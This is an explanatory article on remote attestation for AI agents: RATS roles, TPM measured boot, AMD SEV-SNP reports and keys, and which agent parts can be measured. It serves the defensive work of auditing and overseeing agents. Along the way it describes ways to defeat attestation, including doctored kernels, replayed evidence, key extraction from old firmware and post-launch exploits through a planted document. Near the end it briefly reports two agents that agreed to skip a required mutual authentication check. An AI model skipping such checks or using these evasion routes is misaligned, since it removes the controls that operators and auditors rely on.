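# Remote attestation of the environments in which AI agents run

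## Why an agent's own log is not proof, and what remote attestation adds

Remote attestation lets one computer give another signed evidence about its hardware and the software it is running, so the owner of the second computer can decide whether to rely on the first. A network operator can use it to keep compromised machines off a network, and the FIDO login standard lets a website use it to check the device that read a user's fingerprint. Engineers now propose to use it for AI agents. An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop, chooses a next step and carries it out through tools such as a web browser or a payment interface. Agents often act without a person approving each step, so the people responsible for them learn what happened from a log. The same software usually takes the actions and writes the log.

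A payment example shows the difficulty of relying on an agent's own log. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a person who approves a mandate allowing an agent to pay one named supplier, up to a fixed sum, before an expiry time. The agent later submits a payment instruction to a payment service. Suppose an auditor receives the agent's log months later. One entry gives the supplier's name, an amount under the limit, a reference to the mandate and the word "succeeded", and it has a valid digital signature.

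### What the signature shows

That entry relies on two pieces of cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). It is designed so that changing a single character gives an unrelated hash, and finding two files with the same hash should take an infeasible amount of computing. Logging software often puts the hash of each entry into the next one, which makes a later edit visible because the edited entry no longer matches its stored hash. Sokolov notes that this chain of hashes does not stop someone from cutting entries off the end or keeping two versions of the log for different readers.

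A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the holder keeps secret and a public one that the holder publishes. Software combines the private key with the hash of an entry to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact entry. To find out whose key it is, the auditor looks at a certificate, in which an issuer states, under its own signature, that the public key belongs to a particular holder. Another certificate covers the issuer's key, and this certificate chain continues up to a trust anchor, a key that the auditor already has on file and accepts without further proof. A careful auditor checks every link and confirms that no issuer has revoked a certificate in the chain.

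After all of this the auditor knows that the key belongs to the company's payment agent, and that nobody without the key has altered the entry. Each of the following histories would leave the same valid signature:

- The approved software made the payment and recorded it correctly.
- A developer had changed the software a week earlier, and it now writes the mandate's reference into every entry whether or not it has checked the mandate.
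- An administrator copied the private key to a laptop and composed the entry by hand.
- The company regenerated the whole log the night before the audit, with a fresh and perfectly consistent hash chain.

Every field in an agent's log comes from the same software whose integrity is in question. The signature identifies a key held by the agent runtime (the software that runs the agent's loop), but it does not show what that runtime was. Sokolov calls this the self-report limitation. Looking from the auditor's side, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) similarly conclude in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot by itself give a third party a record that nobody can later disown. A separate recorder helps with that, but it does not show what the agent's machine was running.

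TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, has the same gap as logs. It lets one end authenticate the other, but Mihalcea (2026) points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that this establishes trust in the other end's network identifiers and gives no assurance about its software or hardware. Draft guidance for attestation specifications at the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards) attributes the gap to different assumptions about the attacker. Ordinary protocol analysis trusts the endpoints and assumes the attacker is on the network, whereas in remote attestation the attacker is at the endpoint, perhaps with administrator rights or physical access to the machine. For the payment log, that attacker could be the company that runs the agent.

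### A key the agent's software cannot reach

The remedy is to keep a second key where the agent's software cannot use it freely, and to have another component describe the agent. The standard account of how to do this is *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the IETF published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It divides the machine that produces evidence into a target environment, which is the software under examination, and an attesting environment, which examines that software and signs the findings. The two must be isolated enough that the target cannot tamper with the attesting environment or forge evidence about itself.

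Hardware usually provides the isolation. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores measurements, which are hashes of code, configuration or data taken before the machine uses them. The chip signs these measurements with an attestation key that it protects. Another component, typically firmware, must supply the measurements because the chip does not inspect anything itself, so Birkholz and colleagues count both as part of the attesting environment. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the operator of the host machine is not meant to read or alter. Hardware or firmware measures what goes into the area and signs the measurement. Some TEEs hold a single program and others a whole virtual machine.

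If the payment agent's runtime sits inside a TEE and a company replaces it with a doctored version, the signed evidence will contain a different hash. For an auditor to rely on that hash, somebody has to know which hash belongs to the approved runtime, and somebody has to vouch that the signing key is held in the hardware. RFC 9334 assigns these jobs to separate roles.

### The roles and their messages

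| Role | In the payment case | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that runs the agent | Evidence: signed claims about its hardware and software |
| Endorser | The maker of the processor or security chip | Endorsements: signed statements vouching for the hardware or its signing key |
| Reference value provider | The publisher of the agent runtime | Reference values: known-good measurements |
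| Verifier | A checking service | Attestation results: signed verdicts on evidence |
| Relying party | The payment service on the day, the auditor afterwards | A decision to accept or refuse the action or its record |

The verifier receives evidence, endorsements and reference values, and sends an attestation result to the relying party. The result may be a yes or no, or a longer set of claims about the machine. The verifier's owner sets the policy for what evidence is acceptable, and the relying party's owner sets the policy for how to act on the result. For example, a payment service might accept a slightly outdated runtime for small sums and refuse it for large ones, even though the verifier reports the same facts in both cases.

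Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the machine, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation gives the relying party information about the machine's trustworthiness, and the relying party then decides whether to trust the machine.

### From challenge to decision

RFC 9334 describes two main routes for these messages, and *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) sets out both message by message. The background-check model is named after the way an employer calls a job applicant's previous employers. For the payment, it works as follows.

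1. The agent's machine starts up, and its attesting environment produces claims about the software that loads.
2. The agent asks the payment service to pay the supplier. The service answers with a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have guessed. It can also specify which claims it wants and which attestation keys should sign them.
3. The attesting environment collects the claims, signs them together with the nonce, and returns this evidence. An event log may accompany it, listing the steps that led to the measurements.
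4. The payment service does not try to interpret the evidence. It forwards the evidence and the nonce to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the identity of the attester and the nonce. It then appraises the claims under its policy, using the reference values and endorsements.
6. The verifier returns an attestation result. The payment service applies its own policy to that result and makes or refuses the payment.

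The payment service treats the machine as non-compliant until an authentic result satisfies its policy. Without the nonce, a company could save the evidence from a day when the approved runtime was in place and send it again after replacing the runtime.

In the passport model, the verifier issues its result before the agent's machine contacts the payment service, much as a government issues a passport before the holder reaches a border. The verifier challenges the machine directly, appraises the evidence and returns a signed result. The machine stores the result without needing to parse it, and presents it to the payment service along with the instruction. It can present the same result to a second bank an hour later. The procedure fails if the verifier finds the evidence inadequate, if the result does not satisfy the payment service's policy, or if the machine cannot reach the verifier to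 get a result.

This saves the payment service a call to the verifier for each payment. But someone may change the runtime after the verifier has issued its result, so the result needs an expiry time, which the payment service has to enforce. A thief can also copy a stored result. Birkholz and colleagues sketch one defence, in which the payment service sends its own nonce and the machine signs it with a key confirmed by the attestation result. The background-check model has a privacy drawback, because the evidence passes through the payment service and may contain details about the machine that its owner would rather not share.

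It would not help the auditor to repeat either exchange, because a challenge sent months after the payment yields evidence about the machine on the day of the audit and does not show what was running when the payment was made. Information from the time of the payment must therefore be kept with the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a record to carry the evidence, the attestation result, or a stable reference to either. They add that an auditor may also want the absence of evidence recorded.

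### Whom each party has to trust

The payment service has to trust the verifier. It stores the verifier's public key, or the key of an issuer further up the verifier's certificate chain, and accepts results that trace back to that key. The service doesn't need to know anything about processors or agent runtimes, which is a major reason to use a verifier. A cautious service can require the verifier to undergo attestation too before accepting its results. The service also depends on whoever writes its own policy.

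The verifier depends on more parties. It relies on the manufacturer's assurance that the attestation key is inside genuine hardware, and on the factory that installed the key not to leak it, because anyone who obtains a leaked key can forge evidence. It also relies on the reference value provider for the right hashes and on its owner for a sensible policy. An attacker who can alter the hashes or the policy can get a tampered runtime approved without touching the hardware.

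A verifier can also choose to trust only particular machines, by storing their keys, instead of accepting every device that a manufacturer endorses. Birkholz and colleagues explain that someone with physical access to a device can mount attacks that a remote intruder cannot, so a machine on one's own premises may deserve trust that an identical machine elsewhere does not. This matters for the payment agent, whose machine may well stand in a building that the audited company controls. The agent's operator also has to trust the verifier to keep the evidence confidential, because evidence that reveals a weak firmware version would help an attacker choose a target.

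How much the auditor gains depends on who fills these roles. RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several, which is often harmless, as when a chip maker supplies both endorsements and reference values for its own firmware. But if the company that runs the agent also runs the verifier and supplies the reference values for the runtime, the auditor is still largely taking the company's word. Sokolov points out that tying action records to attestation moves the trust assumptions rather than removing them. This is useful when the newly trusted parties have no stake in the payment, as with a chip maker, which has little reason to lie about whether one supplier was paid.

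### What ran, what happened, and whether it was allowed

If the hardware is genuine, the runtime matches its reference value and the nonce is fresh, attestation gives the auditor good grounds for believing that the approved runtime was running. *On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording* (Kamimura, 2026) distinguishes this from establishing what the system actually did. For example, an approved runtime with a bug can log the payment as "succeeded" after the payment service has rejected the instruction. Attestation of the runtime would pass even though the entry was false. To check the entry, the auditor can compare it with the payment service's own record of the transaction.

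Neither the hardware nor the verifier can determine whether the agent should have made the payment. In Sokolov's scheme, the relying party separately checks that the mandate is valid, that it covers the supplier and the amount, and that nobody has already used the same action identifier. One of the proposed test cases pairs the payment with the wrong mandate, where the platform verdict can stay positive even though the payment is unauthorised.

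Authorisation also has limits. An agent that falls for a forged invoice could pay the right supplier, within the limit and before the expiry time, for goods that nobody ordered, and every check described so far would pass. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their architecture for untrusted agents, but they acknowledge that it does not solve the problems of a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, an operator that colludes across all the roles, or the alignment of the agent's model, meaning whether the model acts as its users intend.

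### The standing of the documents

RFC 9334 is an informational document that represents the consensus of the IETF community but is not an internet standard. It defines roles and messages but does not specify a wire protocol. The interaction models are on course to become a standard. In late October 2026 they were in last call, the final round of comments within the IETF's attestation working group.

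Most of the documents about agents are at a much earlier stage. Individuals can submit Internet-Drafts without the IETF's endorsement, and a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF working group's document list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, which has entries up to 4 November 2026, includes the drafts by Sokolov and Kamimura only as related work that the group has not adopted. Sokolov presents the payment scheme as a sketch and asks the group whether existing mechanisms already cover it.

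The audit architecture is also an individual draft. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a meeting to form a working group on the subject. Kühlewind argued that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened but have no common way to connect a user's intent with the agent's authority and its action. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. The roles of attester, verifier and relying party have agreed meanings, but the formats for an agent's action records are still proposals that may change or lapse.

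## How hardware measures a machine and signs the result

A program's report about itself can't be trusted, so something that is already running has to measure the program before it starts. Engineers build this into the start-up sequence and call it measured boot. In an example from RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, before starting it. The kernel can do the same for an application, such as the payment agent's runtime.

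Each stage must store its measurement where later stages cannot alter it. Otherwise a doctored kernel could replace the bootloader's measurement of it with the approved value. The registers of a TPM serve this purpose. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out a full attestation workflow for these devices.

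### The extend rule

Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that a TPM keeps for boot measurements. It can only extend a register:

**new register = Hash(old register || measurement)**

The two bars mean that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on, and only a restart resets it.

To see the effect in a toy example, suppose that "hashing" a number means dividing it by 97 and keeping the remainder, and that the approved bootloader, kernel and agent runtime have the measurements 41, 17 and 62.

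| Stage and its measurement | Register before | Joined number | Register after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader, 41 | 00 | 0041 | 41 |
| Kernel, 17 | 41 | 4117 | 43 |
| Agent runtime, 62 | 43 | 4362 | 94 |

An approved machine therefore finishes starting up with 94 in its register. Suppose the company has installed a doctored kernel with the measurement 23. The bootloader measures this kernel before starting it, so the register moves from 41 to 49. Once the doctored kernel is running, it controls what goes into the register next. It can load a doctored runtime but submit the approved runtime's measurement, 62. The register then ends at 15 instead of 94, because the kernel can falsify every later measurement but can't remove its own.

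The toy hash is too weak to protect a real machine. The doctored kernel could submit 44 instead of 62, and since 4944 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 94, the register would match that of an approved machine. Anyone can find 44 with a pocket calculator. The real scheme relies on SHA-256, with which finding a measurement that brings the register to a chosen value would take an infeasible amount of computing.

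### Replaying the event log

A verifier cannot tell from the number 94 which programs ran, so the machine also keeps an event log, a list of the measurements in the order software submitted them. When a challenge arrives, the TPM signs the register's value together with the nonce. This signed statement is called a quote, and the machine sends the log with it.

The verifier checks the signature and then replays the log. It starts from zero, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the outcome with the signed value. Here is what happens in the toy example if the company edits the log before sending it:

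| Log that the verifier receives | Value after replay |
|---|---|
| Bootloader, kernel, runtime | 94 |
| Bootloader, runtime (kernel omitted) | 88 |
| Bootloader, runtime, kernel (order changed) | 87 |
| Bootloader, kernel (last entry cut off) | 43 |

Only the complete log in the right order gives the signed value of 94. Each register value is an input to the next calculation, so an omitted or misplaced entry changes every value that follows. Because the TPM holds the final value and signs it separately, a replay also reveals entries missing from the end, which the hash chain in an agent's own log did not. The machine can therefore keep the event log on an ordinary, unprotected disk.

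After a successful replay, the verifier compares each entry with its reference value. This is much more convenient than keeping a list of acceptable final values. If a company has approved five bootloaders, four kernels and six runtimes, it would have to list 120 possible final values but only fifteen individual measurements. The verifier should identify software by each entry's hash, not the description beside it, because the hash that went into the register may not cover the description.

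Replaying the log cannot reveal an event that was never measured. If the approved kernel has a setting that lets it start programs without hashing them, the log will omit those programs and still be consistent. Nothing on the machine measures the read-only code that runs first, so a verifier has to rely on an endorsement of that code, usually from the manufacturer. If somebody has tampered with the code, it can submit the measurements of an approved machine from the beginning.

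### How SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine

A TPM records which software started but does not protect it afterwards. On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough privilege can change the agent runtime in memory without changing the TPM's registers. Confidential virtual machines address this by isolating a whole virtual machine from the server that hosts it. This section examines AMD's version, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging).

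A cloud server runs many virtual machines, called guests, under a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read and change everything in a guest's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. The hardware encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and it detects attempts to swap or replay pages of that memory. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the keys and takes the measurements. It runs its own firmware and starts before the main processor cores.

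The measurement takes place while the hypervisor assembles the guest. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines three commands for this:

1. The hypervisor opens the launch. The firmware sets the launch digest, which will become the measurement, to zero.
2. The hypervisor hands over the guest's initial memory in pages. For every 4-kilobyte piece, the firmware updates the digest and encrypts the piece in place.
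3. The hypervisor closes the launch. The digest is now final, and the guest can start running.

The update follows the same pattern as the extend rule, with more inputs. In simplified form:

**new digest = SHA-384(old digest || hash of the page || type of page || access permissions || address)**

SHA-384 is a hash function related to SHA-256, with a longer output. Because the address and the old digest are both inputs, the same code at a different address, or the same pages in a different order, would give a different result. The firmware leaves the contents of some pages out of the hash, such as the page in which it gives the guest its secret communication keys. Those keys are random, so hashing them would make the digest different at every launch. If a hostile hypervisor labelled a page of malicious code as "unmeasured" to exploit this exemption, the digest would still change, because the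 page's label and address go into it.

With SEV-SNP, the secure processor measures all of the initial memory before any of the guest's code runs. Anyone who has the same files can therefore calculate the expected digest in advance, and the verifier does not need an event log. According to Asad and colleagues, these files are typically the guest's start-up firmware, the Linux kernel, an initial set of files that the kernel unpacks into memory, and the kernel's command line. The digest also covers the initial state of the processor's registers, which determines where execution begins.

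A verifier would normally discover a mismatch only when it examines a report, after the doctored guest has already been running. The guest's owner can prevent this by supplying an identity block at launch, which is a signed statement of the expected digest. At the third step, the firmware compares the expected digest with the measured one and doesn't start the guest if they differ. The identity block is optional, and it helps the auditor little if the payment agent's company both owns the guest and is under suspicion, because the company could sign a block for the doctored version too.

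### Requesting a report

The secure processor produces a report when software in the guest asks for one. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the kernel call that makes this request on Linux, SNP_GET_REPORT. The request passes through the hypervisor, so the guest encrypts it with one of the keys it received at launch. A sequence number lets the firmware detect messages that arrive out of order. The hypervisor can refuse to deliver the request or the reply, but it cannot read or alter either.

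The guest includes 64 bytes of its choice in the request, and the firmware copies them into the report without interpreting them. The guest can use this field to tie other data to the report, such as a verifier's nonce or the hash of a public key it has just generated. If the data is longer than 64 bytes, the guest can put a hash of it in the field.

The main fields of the report come from different parties:

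| Field | Who determines its contents | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Secure processor | The launch digest |
| Report data | Software in the guest | 64 bytes, such as a nonce or the hash of a key |
| Host data | Hypervisor, at launch | 32 bytes that the host chose |
| Policy | Hypervisor, at launch | Rules for this guest, such as whether the host may debug it |
| Firmware versions | Secure processor | The versions now running, those at launch, and the version behind the signing key |
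| Chip identifier | Secure processor | A number unique to the processor, or zero if the host has hidden it |
| Report identifier | Secure processor | A random number that stays the same for as long as this guest exists |
| Privilege level | Requester, within limits that the firmware enforces | Which of four levels inside the guest the request concerns |

The signature covers all of these fields. It means that the secure processor calculated the measurement itself, but only that somebody supplied the bytes in the report data and host data. A guest could put "payment approved" in the report data, and AMD's signature would still be valid.

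A verifier needs to check the policy field as well as the measurement. The hypervisor proposes the policy when it starts the launch, and one setting permits debugging, which lets the host decrypt the guest's memory. The approved agent runtime produces the same measurement with debugging on, so a verifier that checked only the measurement would accept a machine whose memory the operator can read.

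An auditor could also use the report identifier to check whether a company restarted the agent between two payments. Two reports with the same measurement may come from two guests that started from the same files. If they also have the same report identifier, they came from one running guest.

Since October 2024 the specification has also included a command that lets the host request a report about a guest. For such a report, the firmware fills the report data with zeros and sets the privilege-level field to a value that no guest can request. An operator can therefore obtain a genuine report about the payment agent's machine without the agent's involvement, but cannot attach a nonce or a key to it.

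The January 2025 specification describes version 3 of the report format, and Asad and colleagues describe version 5, which adds fields listing the security fixes active at launch and at the time of the report.

### The signing key and AMD's root

The secure processor normally signs reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines a chain of certificates that lets a verifier check that the key belongs to a genuine AMD processor. The chain starts with the AMD Root Key, which AMD creates separately for each product line. The root key certifies an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, which certifies the VCEK.

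The verifier reads the chip identifier and firmware versions from the report and requests the matching certificate from AMD's online key service. The service generates a certificate for that chip and combination of firmware versions. The certificate is valid for seven years, long enough for an audit well after the payment. The verifier then checks the certificate chain and the report's signature. Asad and colleagues advise keeping a copy of the root key in the verifier. A verifier that downloads the root along with everything else could receive a false chain from an attacker on the network.

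The server's operator can set an option that makes the firmware fill the signature field with zeros. This lets the operator withhold usable evidence but does not help it forge any, provided the verifier rejects unsigned reports.

The chip identifier reveals which physical processor a guest is using, so some cloud providers prefer not to disclose it. AMD offers them the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key instead. AMD derives this key from a secret seed it keeps for each participating provider, and the provider loads the key into the machine in encrypted form. A verifier can still confirm that genuine AMD hardware signed the report. But the secret behind the key exists at AMD as well as in the chip, so AMD's custody of the seeds matters more than it does with the VCEK.

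### Why old firmware cannot sign as new firmware

The "versioned" part of the VCEK is a response to an attack on AMD's earlier products, which signed every report with one permanent key per chip. Shen and Qin (2026) recount in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* how an attacker could install an old firmware version with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and then forge reports that listed the newest version. Updating the firmware did not help because the key stayed the same.

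SEV-SNP derives a different key for each version by repeated hashing. Shen and Qin describe the procedure for Milan, the first generation of processors to support it. Each firmware component has a security version number between 0 and 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a vulnerability. The chip also contains a secret root seed. Write this seed as s₂₅₅ and hash it to get the value for the version below:

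**s₂₅₄ = Hash(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = Hash(s₂₅₄), and so on down to s₀**

When the chip starts, the code in its read-only memory looks up the version of the bootloader it is about to run. It hashes the seed 245 times for version 10 and 246 times for version 9. Before the bootloader starts, the code locks the root seed and erases the values for all higher versions.

Suppose an attacker installs version 9 and takes complete control of it. The attacker now has s₉ and can hash it to get s₈, s₇ and the rest. To sign as version 10, the attacker needs s₁₀, which hashes to s₉, but reversing the hash to find it is infeasible. The attacker can still sign reports as version 9, but the matching certificate contains that version number, so a verifier that requires version 10 will reject them.

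Milan has three layers of updatable code: the secure processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware, and the main processor's microcode. The derivation runs once per layer, and each layer's result becomes the seed for the next, so changing the version of any layer changes the final key. Between layers, the result is hashed once more with a fixed prefix of zeros. This keeps the next layer's seed separate from the chain of version values, so that no value in one chain is also a starting point in another.

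Newer firmware can compute the keys of older versions. AMD uses this to let operators keep signing with the previous version's key after an update, until their customers have fetched the new certificates. The attestation report lists the key's version separately from the running version. Outdated firmware, however, should not be able to sign with a newer version's key. This guarantee depends on the root seed staying secret, and Shen and Qin extracted it from a Milan chip using software alone.

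### How other platforms compare

Asad and colleagues think AMD's design differs from its competitors' mostly in naming and firmware interfaces. For anyone relying on the evidence, two other differences matter more: whether the platform can record anything after launch, and which company vouches for the signature.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) also isolate a whole virtual machine. Intel's module measures the initial memory into a launch register, which then stays fixed. Software inside the guest can extend four more registers while it runs, using the same rule as a TPM. The guest's start-up firmware can use them to measure the kernel and its settings, and the kernel can use them to measure applications. A separate Intel component, the quoting enclave, signs the contents of all the registers with a key that traces back to Intel.

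SEV-SNP has only the launch digest, but a guest can add run-time registers in software. Asad and colleagues describe a small service module that runs at the highest of the guest's four privilege levels and can host a virtual TPM. The guest's operating system cannot access the virtual TPM's keys. The launch digest covers the module, and the virtual TPM can hold measurements of whatever loads later.

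An AWS Nitro Enclave is a small virtual machine split off from a customer's larger one, with no disk or direct network connection. The hypervisor measures the enclave and signs the result, whereas SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. Amazon designs the hardware, writes the hypervisor, operates the data centre and certifies the signing key.

| Platform | What it measures | Who signs | Who must be trusted |
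|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial memory and processor state of a virtual machine, in one launch digest | AMD's secure processor | AMD, and whoever has physical possession of the server |
| Intel TDX | Initial memory in a launch register, later software in four run-time registers | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel, whoever has physical possession of the server, and the guest software that extends the run-time registers |
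| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, with separate hashes for its kernel and application | Amazon's hypervisor | Amazon |
| Plain TPM | Whatever the boot code and operating system submit | The TPM chip | The chip's maker, the first boot code, each stage that measures the next, and administrators after start-up |

Everything in Nitro depends on Amazon, so it looks like the weakest of the isolated designs for a customer who wants to keep data secret from Amazon. For the auditor of the payment agent, though, Amazon's signature may be quite good evidence, because Amazon, like a chip maker, has no stake in the payment.

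The same reasoning can count against SEV-SNP and TDX. Both designs rely on whoever hosts the hardware not to mount invasive physical attacks. In a public cloud, the host is the cloud provider, but the payment agent's server may be hosted by the audited company itself, in its own building.

### Containers for evidence

Each of these platforms has its own format. An SEV-SNP report is about a kilobyte of binary data that only specialised software can interpret. Two IETF standards help other software handle such messages, and a reader who opens an attested record will probably see both.

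An Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed list of named claims. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), which the IETF published as RFC 9711, builds it on two existing token formats. One uses JSON, a common text format, and the other uses CBOR, a compact binary equivalent. The simplest example in the RFC has five claims: a nonce, a device identifier, a number for the manufacturer, and the name and version of the software. The JSON form is easy to recognise by claim names such as "eat_nonce" and "ueid".

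A token can contain either an attester's evidence or a verifier's result. A reader has to check which, because the same claim may be the attester's own statement or the verifier's conclusion. The format also sets no minimum level of security. Some implementations protect the signing key in a TPM, and others use only ordinary software.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which became RFC 9999 in July 2026, defines a wrapper for attestation messages. A basic wrapper contains a label for the type of content, the content itself, and optionally a number that indicates whether the content is evidence, a result, an endorsement, reference values or a policy. In JSON, it is a list of two or three items. Software can read the label and pass the content to the right program without interpreting the content itself.

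A wrapper can also hold a collection of messages, which is useful for a server whose main processor, network card and graphics processor each produce their own evidence. The wrapper adds no signature, so the recipient still has to check the signature on the message inside or on a larger structure around the wrapper.

### What happens after the launch

A launch measurement describes what the secure processor loaded, and nothing that happens later changes it. Suppose the payment agent's guest starts on Monday with the approved runtime. On Wednesday an attacker takes control of the runtime by sending the agent a document that exploits a bug. On Thursday a bank sends a new nonce and asks for evidence. The report will have Thursday's nonce, a valid signature and Monday's measurement, which still matches the reference value. The nonce shows only that the secure processor made the report on Thursday.

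An attacker who controls the guest can generally request a report containing any report data, including the hash of a key that the attacker generated. Every signature made with that key would then appear to come from the approved runtime. The attacker has less opportunity to substitute a key if the guest generates its own key and requests its report before accepting any outside input, but may still be able to use the original key from inside the guest.

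Encrypted memory keeps out the hypervisor, but it does not prevent an attack that comes in through the agent's normal inputs. Run-time registers can record measurements of software that loads after launch, if the software already running measures it first. An exploit can alter the runtime directly in memory without loading a file, so it may cause no new measurement.

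## Which parts of an AI agent can be measured

A launch measurement covers the files from which a confidential virtual machine starts. For the payment agent, these may include the runtime, which sends text to a language model and acts on the reply. The reply determines whom the agent pays, and it depends on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and whatever the agent has just read. A company could therefore change what the agent does by editing one sentence of the system prompt, without changing the approved runtime.

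Software can hash any of these parts, because a hash function accepts any sequence of bytes. But a verifier can only check a hash if somebody worked out the right value beforehand, and nobody can do that for an invoice that hasn't been written yet. Hashing the invoice when it arrives is still useful, because if the hash goes into the action record, an auditor can later confirm that a particular document is the one the agent read.

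### The parts and how often they change

| Part | Who can hash it, and when | How often it changes | Can a reference value exist in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime code | The secure processor at launch, or start-up software that extends a virtual TPM | With each release | Yes |
| Model weights | Software in the guest, before loading them | With each model version | Yes |
| Adapters | Software in the guest, before loading them | Whenever the operator retrains one | Yes |
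| System prompt | The runtime, before it calls the model | Often, and at every request if it contains variable text | For the fixed text |
| Tool code on the same machine | Software in the guest, at start-up or on loading | With each tool update | Yes, if the publisher fixes the version |
| Tools on other servers | The machine that runs the tool | Whenever its owner chooses | Only with the owner's help |
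| Policy | The component that enforces it | Per deployment or per request | Yes |
| Memory | The storage software, at each write | Throughout a task | No |
| Retrieved text | The runtime, on arrival | Throughout a task | Rarely |
| Sub-agents | The software that starts them, or their own machine if they run elsewhere | With each release, though the selection may change per task | Yes, for their code |
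| Model behind an outside API | The provider | Whenever the provider chooses | Only with the provider's help |

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that specialises a general model for one job. A verifier that checks only the general model's hash would miss a harmful adapter loaded on top of it. Many system prompts contain the date or the customer's name, so the hash of the whole prompt varies. The runtime can instead hash the fixed template and record the inserted text separately.

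In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) propose fixing an agent's set of tools when a session starts, so that the initial measurement can include all of them. That measurement does not cover tools that the agent loads later. They also point out that measuring each tool does not show whether the combination is safe. A tool that reads files and another that sends email may both be harmless, but an agent with both can leak confidential files.

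A model behind an outside API is the hardest part to measure. The payment agent sends text to the provider and gets text back, but it never holds the weights, so it has nothing to hash. The provider could replace the model and keep the same name.

Ordinary code outside the language model has to do the measuring. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by other researchers in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other but, in one run, agreed to skip the check in one direction. The experimenters attributed this to the language models treating the policy as a negotiable instruction.

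### Measured and asserted claims

A signed token may put a hash next to a plain statement, and the signature covers both equally. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a standard set of claims about agents for the token format described in the previous section. Eleven of them apply to agents in general:

| Subject of the claim | Form |
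|---|---|
| Model weights and architecture | Hash |
| The model's computational graph, meaning the sequence of operations it performs | Hash |
| Policy on what input the agent may process | Hash |
| List of the software the agent depends on | Web address, hash or the list itself |
| Model identifier | Text |
| Training dataset identifier | Text |
| Strength of the privacy protection used in training | Number |
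| How long the agent keeps data | Text, such as "none" or "24h" |
| Owner | Text |
| Capabilities | List |
| APIs the agent may call | List |

Only three of the eleven claims are always hashes. A company could enter "none" for data retention and keep all the data, and the token would still have a valid signature. The draft has no separate claims for the system prompt or the code of the agent's tools, though Messous and colleagues mention such claims as possible later additions. Even a token with every claim filled in would therefore not show the change in the edited prompt.

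If the payment agent's runtime reports the hash of its own model, the hash is only an assertion, because a doctored runtime can copy the approved hash from a public list. Messous and colleagues propose that a trusted parent component report the hash instead. The hardware measures the TEE, and software in the TEE measures the agent's model and policy files. The researchers recommend hashing the model file rather than the weights in memory, so the verifier also has to trust the code that loads the file.

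The token can contain smaller tokens, each with its own signing key. An agent that uses one model to plan and another to read scanned invoices can have a separate entry and hash for each model. For a model behind an outside API, the entry has an identifier that the verifier can match with an endorsement from the provider. The endorsement is evidence that the provider vouches for a model of that name, but it doesn't show which model answered a given request from the agent.

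An earlier proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), relied even more on assertion. It defined eight claims, including one that lists the agent's capabilities, such as web access or running code, and one that lists its constraints, such as a requirement to explain its decisions. The claim for the model may contain a hash or only an identifier. The proposal also included fields for the agent's response to a live test of its abilities and for a certifying authority's signature. The signature can make a claim more credible, but the verifier then relies on that authority's examination of the agent.

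Huang's draft expired in December 2025. Messous and colleagues contrast their claims with that draft, describing theirs as measurable and cryptographically verifiable. This description is true of the hashes but not of the retention period or the list of capabilities. Their February 2026 revision was set to expire on 27 August 2026.

Some assertions can be turned into something a verifier can check. Suppose the payment agent can reach the network only through a gateway that blocks every address not on a list. If the evidence contains the gateway's measurement and the hash of the list, the verifier has good reason to believe that the agent could call only those addresses. No similar method works for "trained on lawful data", because the training happened elsewhere, long before the machine started.

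### What a GPU's report covers

Large models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory and firmware. An attestation report from an AMD or Intel CPU does not cover that memory or firmware. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the host can read or alter a model while the GPU is using it.

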